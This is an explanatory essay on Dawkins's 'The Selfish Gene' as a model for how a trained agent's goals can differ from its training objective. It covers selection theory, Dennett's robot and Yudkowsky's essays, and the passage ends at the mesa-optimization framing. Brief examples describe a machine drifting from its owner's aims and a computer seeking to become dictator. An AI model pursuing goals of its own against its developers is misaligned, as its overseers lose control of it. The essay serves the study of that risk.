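# Dawkins's Selfish Gene as a Model of How a Trained Agent's Goals Differ from What It Was Selected For

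## What Dawkins argued in 1976 about genes and the brains they build

A process that selects among variants by some criterion can produce things whose behaviour is not aimed at that criterion. A breeder who keeps only the fastest puppies of each litter ends up with fast dogs that like chasing rabbits, but nothing in the procedure gives any dog an interest in speed.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, have used natural selection as a model of what training a neural network might produce. They have done so notably in the theory of mesa-optimization, which deals with trained systems that search for ways to reach goals of their own. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training by gradient descent means scoring the network's outputs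 against a chosen measure of error, working out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, moving all the weights a small step that way, and repeating this a great many times. The British biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known account of the biological half of this comparison in *The Selfish Gene* (1976).

### Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins's argument starts with replicators. A replicator is anything that gives rise to copies of itself and whose nature affects how often it does so. He pictured the first ones as molecules in the early seas that happened to act as templates for more molecules like themselves. Copying errors produced varieties, and some became more common because they lasted longer, copied themselves faster or copied themselves more accurately. A molecule that doubles every hour will soon outnumber one that doubles every week, even if the slower one is more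 durable. Some varieties acquired protective walls, which over time became cells and then bodies. He called these containers survival machines, or vehicles. He admitted that this origin story was speculative, but his argument depends little on it. Today the replicators are mostly genes, and the vehicles are plants, animals and bacteria.

Dawkins treated the gene, rather than the animal, as the thing that competes because sexual reproduction breaks up larger combinations of genetic material. Each sexually produced body carries a unique combination of genes that will not recur. Even a whole chromosome lasts only one generation, because paired chromosomes swap segments whenever a body makes sperm or eggs. If each chromosome undergoes one such swap per generation, a stretch half its length has a 50 per cent chance of breaking, and a stretch one-hundredth its length has a 1 per cent chance. Short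 stretches therefore pass intact through long lines of bodies and exist in many copies at once. Dawkins took his definition of a gene from the American biologist George C. Williams, who had argued for selection at the level of the gene in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). It defines a gene as any portion of a chromosome that can last for enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection. Dawkins conceded that he could hardly fail to be right with the word defined that way. However, the existence of such durable stretches is an empirical fact that could have been otherwise. He noted that in a population of flies that never swapped segments, the whole chromosome would count as one gene.

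In the gene's-eye view of evolution, variants of a gene compete for the same place on the chromosomes of later generations, although it is whole bodies that live or die. Dawkins compared genes to oarsmen whom a coach shuffles at random into new crews every day. Each boat wins or loses as a unit, so a good rower sometimes loses because he is in a slow boat, but over many races good rowers are in the winning boat more often than poor ones.

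Dawkins wrote freely of genes "trying" to increase their numbers, but he said that purpose in a gene "is only a metaphor". He explained that the genes whose effects we still see are those whose effects happened to increase their numbers. Critics have disputed both the word "selfish" and the choice of the gene as the unit of selection ever since.

### Hamilton's rule, and the sums that animals do not do

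The gene's-eye view is most useful for explaining behavior that seems to harm the animal itself. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton had worked out the theory behind such behavior in two 1964 papers. An animal's relatives can carry copies of its genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread even when helping harms the carrier. The probability that a relative shares a given rare gene by descent is called relatedness, or *r*. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

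Suppose, then, that a rare gene leads its carrier to give up *c* offspring so that a relative has *b* more. Each offspring forgone would have had an even chance of inheriting the gene, so the act costs *c*/2 copies on average. The relative carries the gene with probability *r* and hands it to each additional offspring with probability one half, which makes a gain of *rb*/2. The gene spreads when

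*rb* > *c*,

which is Hamilton's rule. A sacrifice that costs one offspring pays among full siblings only if it adds more than two, and among first cousins only if it adds more than eight. The quantity that selection tends to increase on this account is inclusive fitness: an organism's effect on the reproduction of itself and its relatives, with each relative weighted by relatedness.

Selfish genes need not make animals selfish, and much of Dawkins's book explains how they can produce generous ones. They need not make people selfish either, though Dawkins was not always careful about this. In the first chapter he urged readers to teach generosity because "we are born selfish", a line he disowned in his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition. In the last chapter he assumed only for the sake of argument that humans are fundamentally selfish, and he hoped that they are capable of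 real altruism.

One of Dawkins's worked examples shows how much arithmetic the theory involves. An animal finds eight mushrooms, each worth 6 units, but can eat only three. If it keeps quiet, it gets 18 units. If it gives a food call, it shares the mushrooms equally with a brother, a cousin and an unrelated neighbour, so each gets two, worth 12 units. The animal counts its own share in full, its brother's at a half, its cousin's at an eighth and the neighbour's at zero. The total is 19.5, so it should call.

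Dawkins argued that animals do not do this sum but follow simple rules that gave roughly the right answer in the conditions where their ancestors lived. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who had anticipated part of Hamilton's idea, remarked that he had no time for such calculations on the two occasions when he pulled possibly drowning people out of the water. A songbird's rule is to feed any small bird in the nest it built, related or not. This works because the chicks there are nearly always its own, and it fails when a cuckoo has laid in the nest. Herring gulls will sit on crude wooden eggs that an experimenter has swapped for their own. They have no need to recognise their eggs, because in nature the eggs do not roll far enough to get mixed up with a neighbour's.

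These cases were observed, so they carry more weight than the mushroom sum, which is made up. They show that an ordinary animal's behaviour can diverge from what selection rewarded, without any foresight or rebellion. The book's fourth chapter, "The gene machine", discusses why selection should produce rules of this kind rather than direct control.

### The gene machine

After describing how animals came to have muscles, nerves and brains, Dawkins asked what it means for a machine to have a goal. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine spins two balls on hinged arms. As it speeds up, the balls fly outwards and close the steam valve, and as it slows, they drop and open the valve, so the engine settles near a particular speed. A purposive machine of this type measures the gap between its present state and a target state, and works harder when the gap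 is larger. Its goal is the state it tends to return to. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and Dawkins extended the point to guided missiles and to animals searching for food.

Under this definition, a machine's goal depends on the mechanism as it stands, not on the purpose of whoever or whatever made it. If an engineer sets a governor to the wrong speed, that speed is still the governor's goal.

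He turned next to chess programs, which in 1976 played at the level of a good amateur. He argued that the programmer does not dictate each move, and that the program chooses its own moves once play begins. The programmer cannot list a reply to every position because there are too many positions, and for the same reason the program cannot try every continuation. Instead, the programmer can supply the rules in compact form (a bishop's move changes both of its coordinates by the same amount) and some general advice, such as not to leave the king unguarded.

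A programmer could still interrupt the game, so for a case without that possibility Dawkins borrowed the plot of *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction novel by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. A civilisation 200 light-years away wants to influence distant worlds. Its people cannot travel that far, and conversation is useless when a message takes 200 years each way. Instead, they repeatedly broadcast coded instructions for building and programming a computer. People on Earth build it, and it nearly makes itself dictator before the hero destroys it with an axe. The Andromedans could not steer the computer, answer its questions or even know it existed. Their message had to contain every instruction from the start, and those instructions had to work on a range of planets they knew nothing about.

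In the novel, the computer becomes dangerous because its makers did not have kind intentions. As Dawkins used it, the story is therefore about control at a distance, and no machine in it drifts from its designers' aims.

Genes are in the Andromedans' position because they act slowly. A gene affects the world by influencing which proteins a cell makes, and building an embryo out of proteins takes months. Behaviour happens in seconds or fractions of a second, as when an owl passes overhead and a mouse has to move. Genes cannot take part in that decision, but they can influence beforehand the construction of a nervous system that will decide quickly by itself. Dawkins added that the comparison is imperfect in one way, since genes are both the senders of the message and the message.

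Genes build an animal before it meets its environment, so its design amounts to a prediction about that environment. Polar bears have thick white coats because bears with such coats survived in a cold, snowy place, and the coat suits a cub only if its surroundings are similar. If the cub were moved to a desert, the prediction would be wrong. There may be no better way to produce a suitable coat, but a better way to produce suitable behaviour is to build an animal that learns.

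### The list of rewards

Dawkins suggested imagining the inherited program as two lists and a rule. The first list contains things that count as rewarding: a sweet taste in the mouth, orgasm, mild temperature and a smiling child. The second contains things that count as nasty, among them pain, nausea, an empty stomach and a screaming child. The rule is to repeat whatever led to something on the first list and avoid repeating whatever led to something on the second.

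Such a program is short because it replaces a long list of instructions about what to eat and where to shelter. It also works in surroundings that no ancestor encountered, since the animal finds out for itself which local fruit is sweet. But it still depends on the prediction that sweet things will nourish and that orgasm will accompany copulation. Dawkins observed that saccharine and masturbation "are not anticipated", and neither is the danger of eating too much sugar where it is unnaturally plentiful.

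In his three examples, reward stops tracking benefit in two different ways. Saccharine gives the taste without the food, and masturbation gives the orgasm without any chance of conception. Sugar is food, but its taste is a reliable sign of benefit only within the range of quantities that ancestors could find. The learning works well in all three cases, so an animal that learns faster will get to the saccharine sooner.

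The lists are an illustration, and Dawkins cited no experiment for them. He was not proposing that brains contain these particular entries, and a real animal's motives are surely messier. The passage supports the conditional claim that if selection equips an animal with rewards that were proxies for gene survival in the past, the animal will pursue those rewards even where they are no longer proxies for it.

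This kind of learning changes the brain but not the genes, so each generation starts again from the inherited lists. The chapter then turns to simulation. Trial and error takes time and energy, and some errors are fatal. An animal that can imagine the results of several actions can reject the fatal ones without trying them. Dawkins guessed that subjective consciousness was the culmination of this ability, though he called the origin of consciousness the deepest mystery in modern biology. Simulation also widens the gap shown in the saccharine example, because an animal that can plan may set out to make a sugar substitute instead of having to find one by chance.

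Over this sequence the brain takes over more and more of the decisions. Dawkins summarised genes as the policy-makers and brains as the executives, but learning and simulation let the executives make policy too. If this trend ran its full course, he wrote, genes would give the survival machine one overall instruction, to "do whatever you think best to keep us [the genes] alive." Such an animal's own goal would be roughly what selection had favoured all along, and it would lose interest in saccharine once it learned what saccharine was. He wrote that no species had yet reached this point.

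### Rebellion

Human beings have the strongest powers of simulation of any species. Near the end of his account of simulation, Dawkins wrote that brains can even rebel against the genes, and he gave the example of people who choose to have fewer children than they could.

Having fewer offspring than the body could produce can still serve the genes. The ornithologist David Lack had argued that birds lay clutches of moderate size because a pair that hatches too many chicks cannot feed them and ends up with fewer survivors, and Dawkins features this argument prominently in his chapter on family planning. A small family counts as rebellion against the genes only if the parents could have raised more children successfully and chose not to. Many people plainly do choose that, but Dawkins offered no figures.

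The eleventh chapter, which closes the 1976 edition, returns to the theme and complicates it by introducing a second kind of replicator. Memes are units of culture, such as tunes and ideas, that spread from brain to brain by imitation. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but the idea of celibacy might do well among priests if unmarried priests have more time to pass their ideas on. A person who defies the genes may thus be acting on an idea that spread because it promoted its own transmission. Dawkins nonetheless ended with what he called qualified hope, writing, "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." He argued that people, unlike replicators, have foresight, so they can see the long-term benefit of cooperating and can sit down together to arrange it.

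Some readers thought this contradicted everything before it. In *Not in Our Genes* (1984), Steven Rose, Leon Kamin and Richard Lewontin accused him of holding that genes fix behaviour and then bringing in free will to escape the consequences. Dawkins replied in an endnote to the 1989 edition that he had never believed this about genes, only that they influence behaviour statistically and that other influences can modify, override or reverse their effect. His critics presumably agreed that sexual desire evolved by natural selection, he wrote, and presumably had no trouble curbing their own when they needed to. He argued that brains are separate enough from genes to rebel against them, and that people do so "in a small way every time we use contraception".

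The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it groups curbing a desire together with using contraception, which chapter 4 gives reason to separate. Someone who curbs a desire goes against a built-in reward for the sake of something else. A couple using contraception need not curb any desire, because sex is as rewarding as before but no longer leads to pregnancy. Their behavior is much closer to chapter 4's saccharine example than to revolt.

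## Whether natural selection has one objective

Contraception departs from what selection favours only if selection favours something definite. Writers who say what evolution optimizes for usually name reproduction, inclusive fitness or the spread of genes, as though these were interchangeable. The three often coincide, but biologists and philosophers have argued for almost fifty years about the cases in which they differ, and about whether evolution optimizes for anything at all.

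### Midgley's attack and Dawkins's reply

In *Gene-juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley wrote that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. She accused Dawkins of calling the selfishness a metaphor whenever the literal meaning got him into trouble, while relying on the literal meaning to get from selfish genes to selfish people. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) answered that biologists define selfishness by an act's effect on chances of survival and ignore motives. By that definition, an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so spared the saplings around it. Dawkins had the better of this exchange, since the gene's-eye view doesn't require genes to have motives, but his own line about being "born selfish" had invited the misreading.

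Midgley also attacked the idea that selection has a single aim. She argued that the word "select" suggests one, as when an employer picks the workers who will maximize profits. But no one can follow the instruction "maximize profits" without knowing when the profits will be counted. A person could go all out for six months and then collapse, or live frugally for decades. The number of descendants also depends on when they are counted, because a gene for webbed feet may be a burden now and a necessity long after its first carrier has died. She thought "maximum genetic fitness" did not solve the problem, because having many surviving relatives is what it means to be selected and so cannot also be the aim of selection.

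Dawkins preferred to treat gene survival, rather than the organism's inclusive fitness, as what is maximized. He had defined inclusive fitness, half in jest, as the property of an organism that will "appear to be maximized when what is really being maximized is gene survival". This changes what is counted but does not settle when to count it. Population geneticists usually work one generation at a time. Their models give the change in gene frequencies from parents to offspring, then start again from the new frequencies. In this sense, selection has a criterion but no long-term target. Dawkins seems to have accepted this. In *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) he wrote that birds' wings are obviously for flying, but that what DNA is for is "the forbidden question", because DNA is not for anything. Selection's criterion can still differ from an animal's goals despite Midgley's objection, because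 the criterion need only be a rule for which variants become common, without anyone intending the result.

### The bookkeeping objection

In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accepted that one can record evolution by natural selection as changes in gene frequencies, but they doubted that the record explains the changes. Their best-known example was the sickle-cell gene, which gives people with one copy some protection against malaria and causes sickle-cell disease in people with two.

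Some round numbers, invented for illustration, show the difficulty. Suppose that in a malarial region everyone with one copy survives to have children, along with 90 per cent of people with no copy and 10 per cent of people with two. While the gene is rare, nearly every copy sits in a person who has only one, so almost all copies survive and the gene spreads. As it becomes commoner, more copies end up paired with each other. If *q* is the gene's share of all copies at that place on the chromosome, its average survival is

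(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9*q*,

and the average survival of the ordinary version is

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1*q*.

Both versions of the gene survive at the same rate, 91 per cent, when *q* = 0.1, and their frequencies stop changing. Even then, 9 per cent of every generation dies before having children, most from malaria and the rest from sickle-cell disease. Sober and Lewontin concluded that selection here acts on people according to the pair of genes they have. The survival rate for a single gene is an average calculated afterwards, and it obscures the fact that the same gene can prevent death or cause it, depending on which gene it is paired with.

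The example also gives a reason to doubt that selection "optimizes". People with one copy do best, but selection cannot fill a population with them, because on average half the children of two such parents have either no copy or two, and so are less fit.

In *The Return of the Gene* (1988), the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended the gene-centred view of selection. They treated a gene's partner on the other chromosome as part of its environment, so that averaging the gene's fitness across different partners is like averaging the survival of dark moths across sooty woods, where they do well, and clean woods, where they do badly. Nobody dismisses the moths' average as an artefact. Dawkins had anticipated part of this argument in 1981, when he wrote that a gene "for" brown eyes is one that makes the difference between brown eyes and some other colour, given a normal environment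 that includes the body's other genes. He compared the genes to a recipe, in which no word corresponds to a particular crumb of the cake, but changing one word can change the whole cake.

Sterelny and Kitcher argued that biologists may describe the same process as selection of genes or of organisms, and that no fact makes either description the right one. In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, Lloyd (2005) rejected this pluralism, including the claim that gene-level accounts can give an independent causal explanation of every case of selection.

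Dawkins replied that the two camps were answering different questions, one about vehicles and the other about replicators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, he wanted the debate over units of selection to be about replicators. The philosopher David Hull gave the vehicle's role the more active name "interactor". When Midgley quoted the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's remark that selection cannot see genes directly, Dawkins agreed and said he could not imagine what it would mean for selection to see them directly.

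This does not settle what causes what in the sickle-cell case. But everyone in the dispute can accept the same survival figures and predict the same frequencies, so choosing between their accounts cannot change what any animal pursues.

### Selection among groups

Another candidate for X is the good of the group. Dawkins wrote in 1981 that selection among groups cannot work in nature except under very special conditions, but he saw promise in a suggestion by the philosopher J. L. Mackie about one of Dawkins's models. In that model, "cheats" accept favours and never return them, while "grudgers" help everyone except those who have refused them help. Whichever type passes a critical share of the population takes over. Separate populations would therefore end up almost all cheats or almost all grudgers, which would provide the large differences that selection among groups needs.

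Altruists can have fewer offspring than their selfish neighbours in every group and still become more common overall. For example, one group might have 80 altruists with 2.5 offspring each and 20 selfish animals with 3 each, while a second has 20 altruists with 1 offspring each and 80 selfish animals with 1.5 each. The altruists' share falls from 80 to 77 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 14 per cent in the second. Over the two groups together, it rises from 50 to 55 per cent, because the group with more altruists produces many more young. Supporters of multilevel selection describe such a case as selection among groups outweighing selection within them.

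Hamilton's rule gives the same result. An animal has 0.5 fewer offspring by being an altruist, and would have 2.5 more by living in a group made up entirely of altruists rather than one with none. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68 per cent altruist (counting itself), and the average selfish animal in one that is 32 per cent altruist. The difference, 0.36, takes the place of relatedness in the rule, and 0.36 × 2.5 = 0.9, which exceeds 0.5.

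Not everyone accepts that the two methods are equally good. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson, in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), argued that inclusive fitness theory works only under narrow assumptions and that ordinary population genetics works better. One problem is that the effects of helping may not be additive. If two helpers at a nest raise far more than twice as many young as one helper, there is no fixed benefit *b* to put into Hamilton's rule. More than 100 biologists replied in *Nature* in 2011 that inclusive fitness theory is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection itself and has made successful predictions, for instance about the ratio of males to females that insect colonies raise.

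The dispute over Hamilton's rule depends largely on what *b* and *c* mean. If they are the fixed effects of an act, the rule can fail. If they are statistical averages over a population, it holds very generally, but the averages may change as the population does, so inclusive fitness is then not a fixed quantity that selection steadily increases. Anyone who writes "inclusive fitness" in place of X therefore needs to qualify it. The dispute has little bearing on the gap between selection and motive, because neither side thought that a worker ant, or a person, aims at inclusive fitness.

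### A gene that spreads by harming its carrier

An animal usually passes each of its two versions of a gene to half of its offspring. In meiotic drive, one version gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm, often by disabling sperm that carry the other version. In house mice, males with one copy of the *t* haplotype, a driving stretch of chromosome, may pass it to 90 per cent or more of their offspring.

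Consider a rare gene that reaches 90 per cent of a carrier's offspring and cuts the carrier's fertility by 20 per cent. In a population of constant size the average animal has two surviving offspring, so an ordinary gene leaves 2 × 0.5 = 1 copy of itself. The driving gene leaves

2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44.

At that rate it multiplies about 38-fold in ten generations while it is rare, even though its carriers have fewer young than their neighbours. It would spread even if it cut fertility by 40 per cent. If two copies do no more harm than one, it will replace its rival completely, leaving the whole population a fifth less fertile.

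Here "evolution optimizes for reproduction" is wrong if it refers to the reproduction of animals. "Evolution optimizes for the spread of genes" avoids that error but doesn't describe a single objective, because genes in one body can be under selection in opposite directions. A gene on another chromosome reaches half the carrier's offspring whatever the driving gene does, so it loses a fifth of its copies. Selection would favour a mutation there that restored fair division and full fertility, because it would leave 1 copy for every 0.8 left by other versions of the gene. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1980 that much DNA may be parasitic in a related way, spreading within the genome without benefiting the animal.

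Most genes share an animal's fate, and many more would gain from suppressing a driver than from helping it. This is probably one reason animals look so well designed for reproduction despite such conflicts.

### Hawks and doves

Selection can lower the average success of a population even when no gene biases inheritance in its own favor. Dawkins showed this in chapter 5 of his book with a game from the British biologist John Maynard Smith. Animals compete for something worth 50 points. "Hawks" fight until they win or are seriously injured, and an injured hawk loses 100 points. "Doves" only threaten, and they retreat if attacked. When two doves meet, each loses 10 points for the time wasted on a long display.

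When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of getting 50 or −100, an average of −25. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 50 and the dove gets nothing. When two doves meet, one gets 40 and the other −10, an average of 15.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's average score | −25 | 50 |
| Dove's average score | 0 | 15 |

The teaching handout *Hawk/Dove example from Dawkins* uses these payoffs to show that each type can spread in a population made up of the other. A lone dove among hawks scores 0 while the hawks average −25, and a lone hawk among doves scores 50 while the doves average 15. If hawks make up a share *h* of the population, a hawk averages 50 − 75*h* and a dove 15 − 15*h*. These are equal when *h* = 7/12, so the population settles at seven hawks to five doves, and both types average 6.25.

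A population of doves would average 15 points. The best mixture, one hawk to five doves, would average about 16.7. Selection moves a population away from both, because in each a hawk does better than a dove. The points stand for reproductive success, so selection here lowers the population's average reproductive success by favouring the individuals that have more of it. The numbers are invented and real contests are less tidy, but the result requires only that an animal's best behaviour varies with what the others do.

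### Treating organisms as maximizers

Biologists who study animal behavior nevertheless get good results by asking what an animal would do if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist and former student of Dawkins, has spent decades trying to justify this practice mathematically through his Formal Darwinism project. He proves links between the equations for changing gene frequencies and those for an agent that chooses the best available option. For example, if every organism is already doing the best it can, selection on the existing variants produces no expected change, and no new variant within the available range would do better. If some organisms do better than others, genes associated with doing better become more common.

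This claim is about individuals, so the low average among hawks and doves does not refute it. At seven hawks to five doves, no animal could do better by switching strategies, which is all that maximizing means when the outcome depends on others. However, Grafen's proofs assume that each of a parent's two copies of a gene is equally likely to be inherited, which rules out meiotic drive, and his version for inclusive fitness assumes that the effects of social acts combine by simple addition.

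In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at Bristol, distinguished treating an organism as an agent with a goal from treating natural selection itself as an agent, "Mother Nature", who chooses among designs. He thought treating organisms as agents could be justified where an organism's traits work together towards one end. Meiotic drive weakens that unity, since one part of the genome gains at the expense of the rest. Okasha was more doubtful about Mother Nature, because selection does not in general push a population towards its highest average fitness, as the hawk-dove game illustrates. "Evolution optimizes for X" treats selection as an agent in this second, more doubtful sense.

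Even where Grafen's conditions hold, his result concerns what organisms do, and the "goal" is one that a biologist ascribes to explain their behavior. It does not show that any part of an animal's brain represents fitness. Dawkins's songbird stops behaving like a fitness maximizer when a cuckoo lays an egg in its nest. Even if all of Grafen's theorems are correct, they do not narrow the gap between selection's criterion and the bird's motives.

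### The fiftieth anniversary

The book's fiftieth anniversary in 2026 drew defenders, such as Weir (2026) in *Crystallising Darwinism*, and critics who objected less to its mathematics than to its picture of living things. Andrew Brown complained in the Church Times in June that Dawkins had denied all agency to the agents that do the selecting. Noble, Noble and Bourret argued in *We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed* that genes are tools that biologists have mistaken for the controllers of living systems.

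Nathaniel Comfort, a historian of biology at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar case in *Nature* in October. He was troubled by "the determinism baked into" the gene's-eye view and by the passivity of the organism, which he took to imply that traits such as aggression are hard-wired. He advised readers to look elsewhere. The biologist Jerry Coyne (2026), in *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selish Gene at 50*, replied within the month that selfish genes need not produce selfish or aggressive individuals. He also criticised the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, a programme that Comfort favours. Its supporters want evolutionary theory to give more weight to chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering their sequence, to development that varies with the environment, and to organisms' effects on their surroundings. Coyne held that existing theory accommodates all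 of these.

Coyne is right about what the book says on aggression. Comfort also described Dawkins's organism as "a 'vehicle', a mere 'replicator'", which conflates the two things Dawkins took the most trouble to separate. But Coyne accepted the charge of passivity. He wrote that organisms "*are* passive" because whatever they do to influence the spread of genes is itself a product of selfish genes.

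That is a claim about where behaviour comes from, not a description of it. Animals that were passive in the everyday sense would have no goals to compare with selection's criterion, but Dawkins's fourth chapter describes many animals that learn, predict and choose. Past selection may have produced all of these abilities, as Coyne says, and a person may still use the resulting brain to have fewer children.

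The critics' stronger point is that organisms change their surroundings, and this changes which genes selection favours. The traits that help a beaver spread its genes depend partly on the dams beavers have built. Herders kept cattle because they wanted milk and meat. This made it an advantage to be able to digest milk as an adult, and genes for doing so became common among their descendants.

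## How the distinction reached AI alignment, 1987 to 2022

Dawkins's distinction between what selection favours and what brains pursue reached AI alignment mostly through other writers. A philosopher and a cognitive scientist credited him by name, but the best-known alignment writers credited evolutionary psychologists or gave no source.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett turned Dawkins's survival machines into a thought experiment about a robot. He asked readers to suppose that they wanted to see the twenty-fifth century and could last that long only by hibernating in a capsule, which would need power and protection for about four hundred years. They could choose a good site and hope it stayed good, as a plant in effect does, or house the capsule in a large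 robot that could move away from danger and find its own energy. The robot would have to set subsidiary goals for itself, because its hibernating owner could not give it orders and other people's robots might compete for the same supplies.

Some of those goals may be bad for the sleeper. The robot might spend a century on an ill-judged project, or another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission for a different one. Unlike the computer in *A for Andromeda*, this machine can drift from what its designer wanted. But Dennett's robot starts with its owner's survival as its top-level goal and goes wrong in pursuing it, whereas Dawkins's saccharine-eating animal never had gene survival as a goal.

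Dennett's story was about meaning, not the safety of robots. Many philosophers thought that a robot's internal states have meaning only because its makers gave them one, while human thoughts have meaning of their own. Dennett replied that people are in the robot's position, with genes in place of the sleeper, and he called his story a variation on Dawkins. In Dennett (1994), *Postscript, 1994*, he recalled his surprise that philosophers had dismissed this idea as too radical, and he again credited Dawkins. At a 2006 event for the thirtieth anniversary of Dawkins's book, he said that reading it had changed his life.

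In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich took even more from Dawkins, including the terms "replicator" and "vehicle" and the idea of rebellion in the title. He relied on Dawkins's popular summary of the biology and held that no dispute over its details affected his argument. He agreed that Hull's word "interactor" describes organisms better, but kept "vehicle" because he wanted readers to find it disturbing.

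Stanovich added an account of how a person might rebel. He distinguished fast, automatic mental systems from slower analytic thinking, which can sometimes override them. Like Dawkins, he thought genes leave complex animals to make many decisions themselves, and this freedom lets a person's goals conflict with the spread of genes. A review in Prospect illustrated the conflict with contraception.

Stanovich sided with the vehicle and wanted people to define their own goals. In the comparison with AI, developers take the place of the genes, so alignment researchers want to prevent the kind of outcome he hoped for.

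### Why organisms are adaptation-executers

The version of the distinction that alignment writers adopted came from a dispute about how to study human behaviour. In the 1980s some researchers tested evolutionary ideas by asking whether people's present behaviour maximized their number of descendants. One of them, Robin Dunbar, suggested that varied social systems might all express one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

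In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) argued that no brain could work by a single rule to maximise reproduction. He compared it to a chess program whose only instruction was "win", which defines success but gives no help in choosing a move. A brain needs many mechanisms with narrower functions, such as recognising faces or avoiding poisons, and none of them needs to represent reproduction as a goal.

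As Symons said in his chess analogy, a bare instruction to win is not a design, but a system with enough other components can still have winning as its goal. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself, and came to play far better than any human. Its training rewarded winning, but the finished program also contained a search procedure and learned estimates of which positions were promising.

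In *The Past Explains the Present*, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides (1990) explained why selection cannot tailor behaviour to each situation. Selection influences an animal's behaviour only through which animals left descendants in earlier generations. If surroundings change, selection can change which genes are common in later generations, but it cannot correct what a living animal does. Behaviour, like the polar bear's coat, therefore suits the present only as far as the present resembles the past.

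Tooby and Cosmides also suggested that people mistake evolution's "goal" for the organism's goal because they confuse two processes. Selection retains the variants that reproduce best, which looks a little like pursuing a goal. Some brain mechanisms do pursue goals, by representing a state of the world and adjusting behaviour until it comes about. In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides described organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers, meaning that organisms run the mechanisms selection left them with and do not themselves calculate fitness.

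Their 1990 paper cites *The Selfish Gene* among many other works. The only work by Dawkins that Symons cites is a later book, *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The argument overlaps with Dawkins's, but these writers developed it in response to their own opponents and drew at least as much on George Williams as on Dawkins.

Symons cited as evidence a study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa who had only recently been introduced to tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious damage to their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, to earn a supply that lasted twelve hours. Men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men had more trouble obtaining wives. If the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them, there is no need to look for a hidden reproductive benefit.

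He also observed that most people in industrial societies choose to have many fewer children than they could. They know they could have more, because they can see that some couples of ordinary means raise very large families. This is better evidence than the smoking example because it concerns reproduction directly and involves no addictive drug. But Symons also reported Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved *too* maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are so many more of them than before. Adaptation-executers can reproduce very successfully as long as their mechanisms still suit their surroundings.

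### Yudkowsky's essays of 2007

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought this argument to the readers who later made up much of the alignment field. His 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from Tooby and Cosmides, credits their 1992 work and doesn't mention Dawkins.

Yudkowsky's main example, close to one of Dawkins's, is the liking for sugar and fat, which once directed people to scarce calories and now leads them to ice cream. He compared the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw just because its designer meant it to turn screws. The tool has the shape its designer gave it but not the designer's purpose. Taste buds had no designer, and people inherited them from a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children.

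A second essay from the same month, *Thou Art Godshatter*, asks why evolution did not build people who care only about inclusive fitness. Such people would eat because they believed food helped them reproduce, and would stop eating sweets once sweets became harmful. Yudkowsky thought such a creature was possible in principle. His view is closer to that of Dawkins, who imagined an animal with one overall instruction, than to that of Symons, who thought a general fitness-maximizer was impossible.

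Yudkowsky explained this by the order in which learning and planning evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. A reward, such as the taste of an apple, had to come soon after the behaviour it encouraged, even though the benefit to reproduction came much later. When human ancestors began to plan, the easiest change was for them to plan how to get the rewards they already had. Replacing those rewards with a single concern for fitness would have required a redesign, and evolution works by small changes. He called the resulting human motives "a thousand shards of desire".

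This is a plausible history, but the essay offers no direct evidence for it. The same explanation would apply to another kind of training only if that training also had to install rewards before the system could understand the objective behind them. Neither essay discusses how to train an AI system.

### Hubinger and colleagues' vocabulary

Others had already made the connection to AI, or soon would. The mesa-optimization page on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted to a mailing list in December 2003. The idea was later called "optimization daemons", meaning optimizers that arise when a process puts heavy optimization pressure on another system. An article with that title appeared on Arbital, an explanatory website, probably in 2016. The standard example of a daemon was humanity, which arose from natural selection.

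In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wanted to replace this term, which they thought misleading. They wrote that it had come out of discussions about humans and evolution and made the idea sound too human. For their replacement, they first defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

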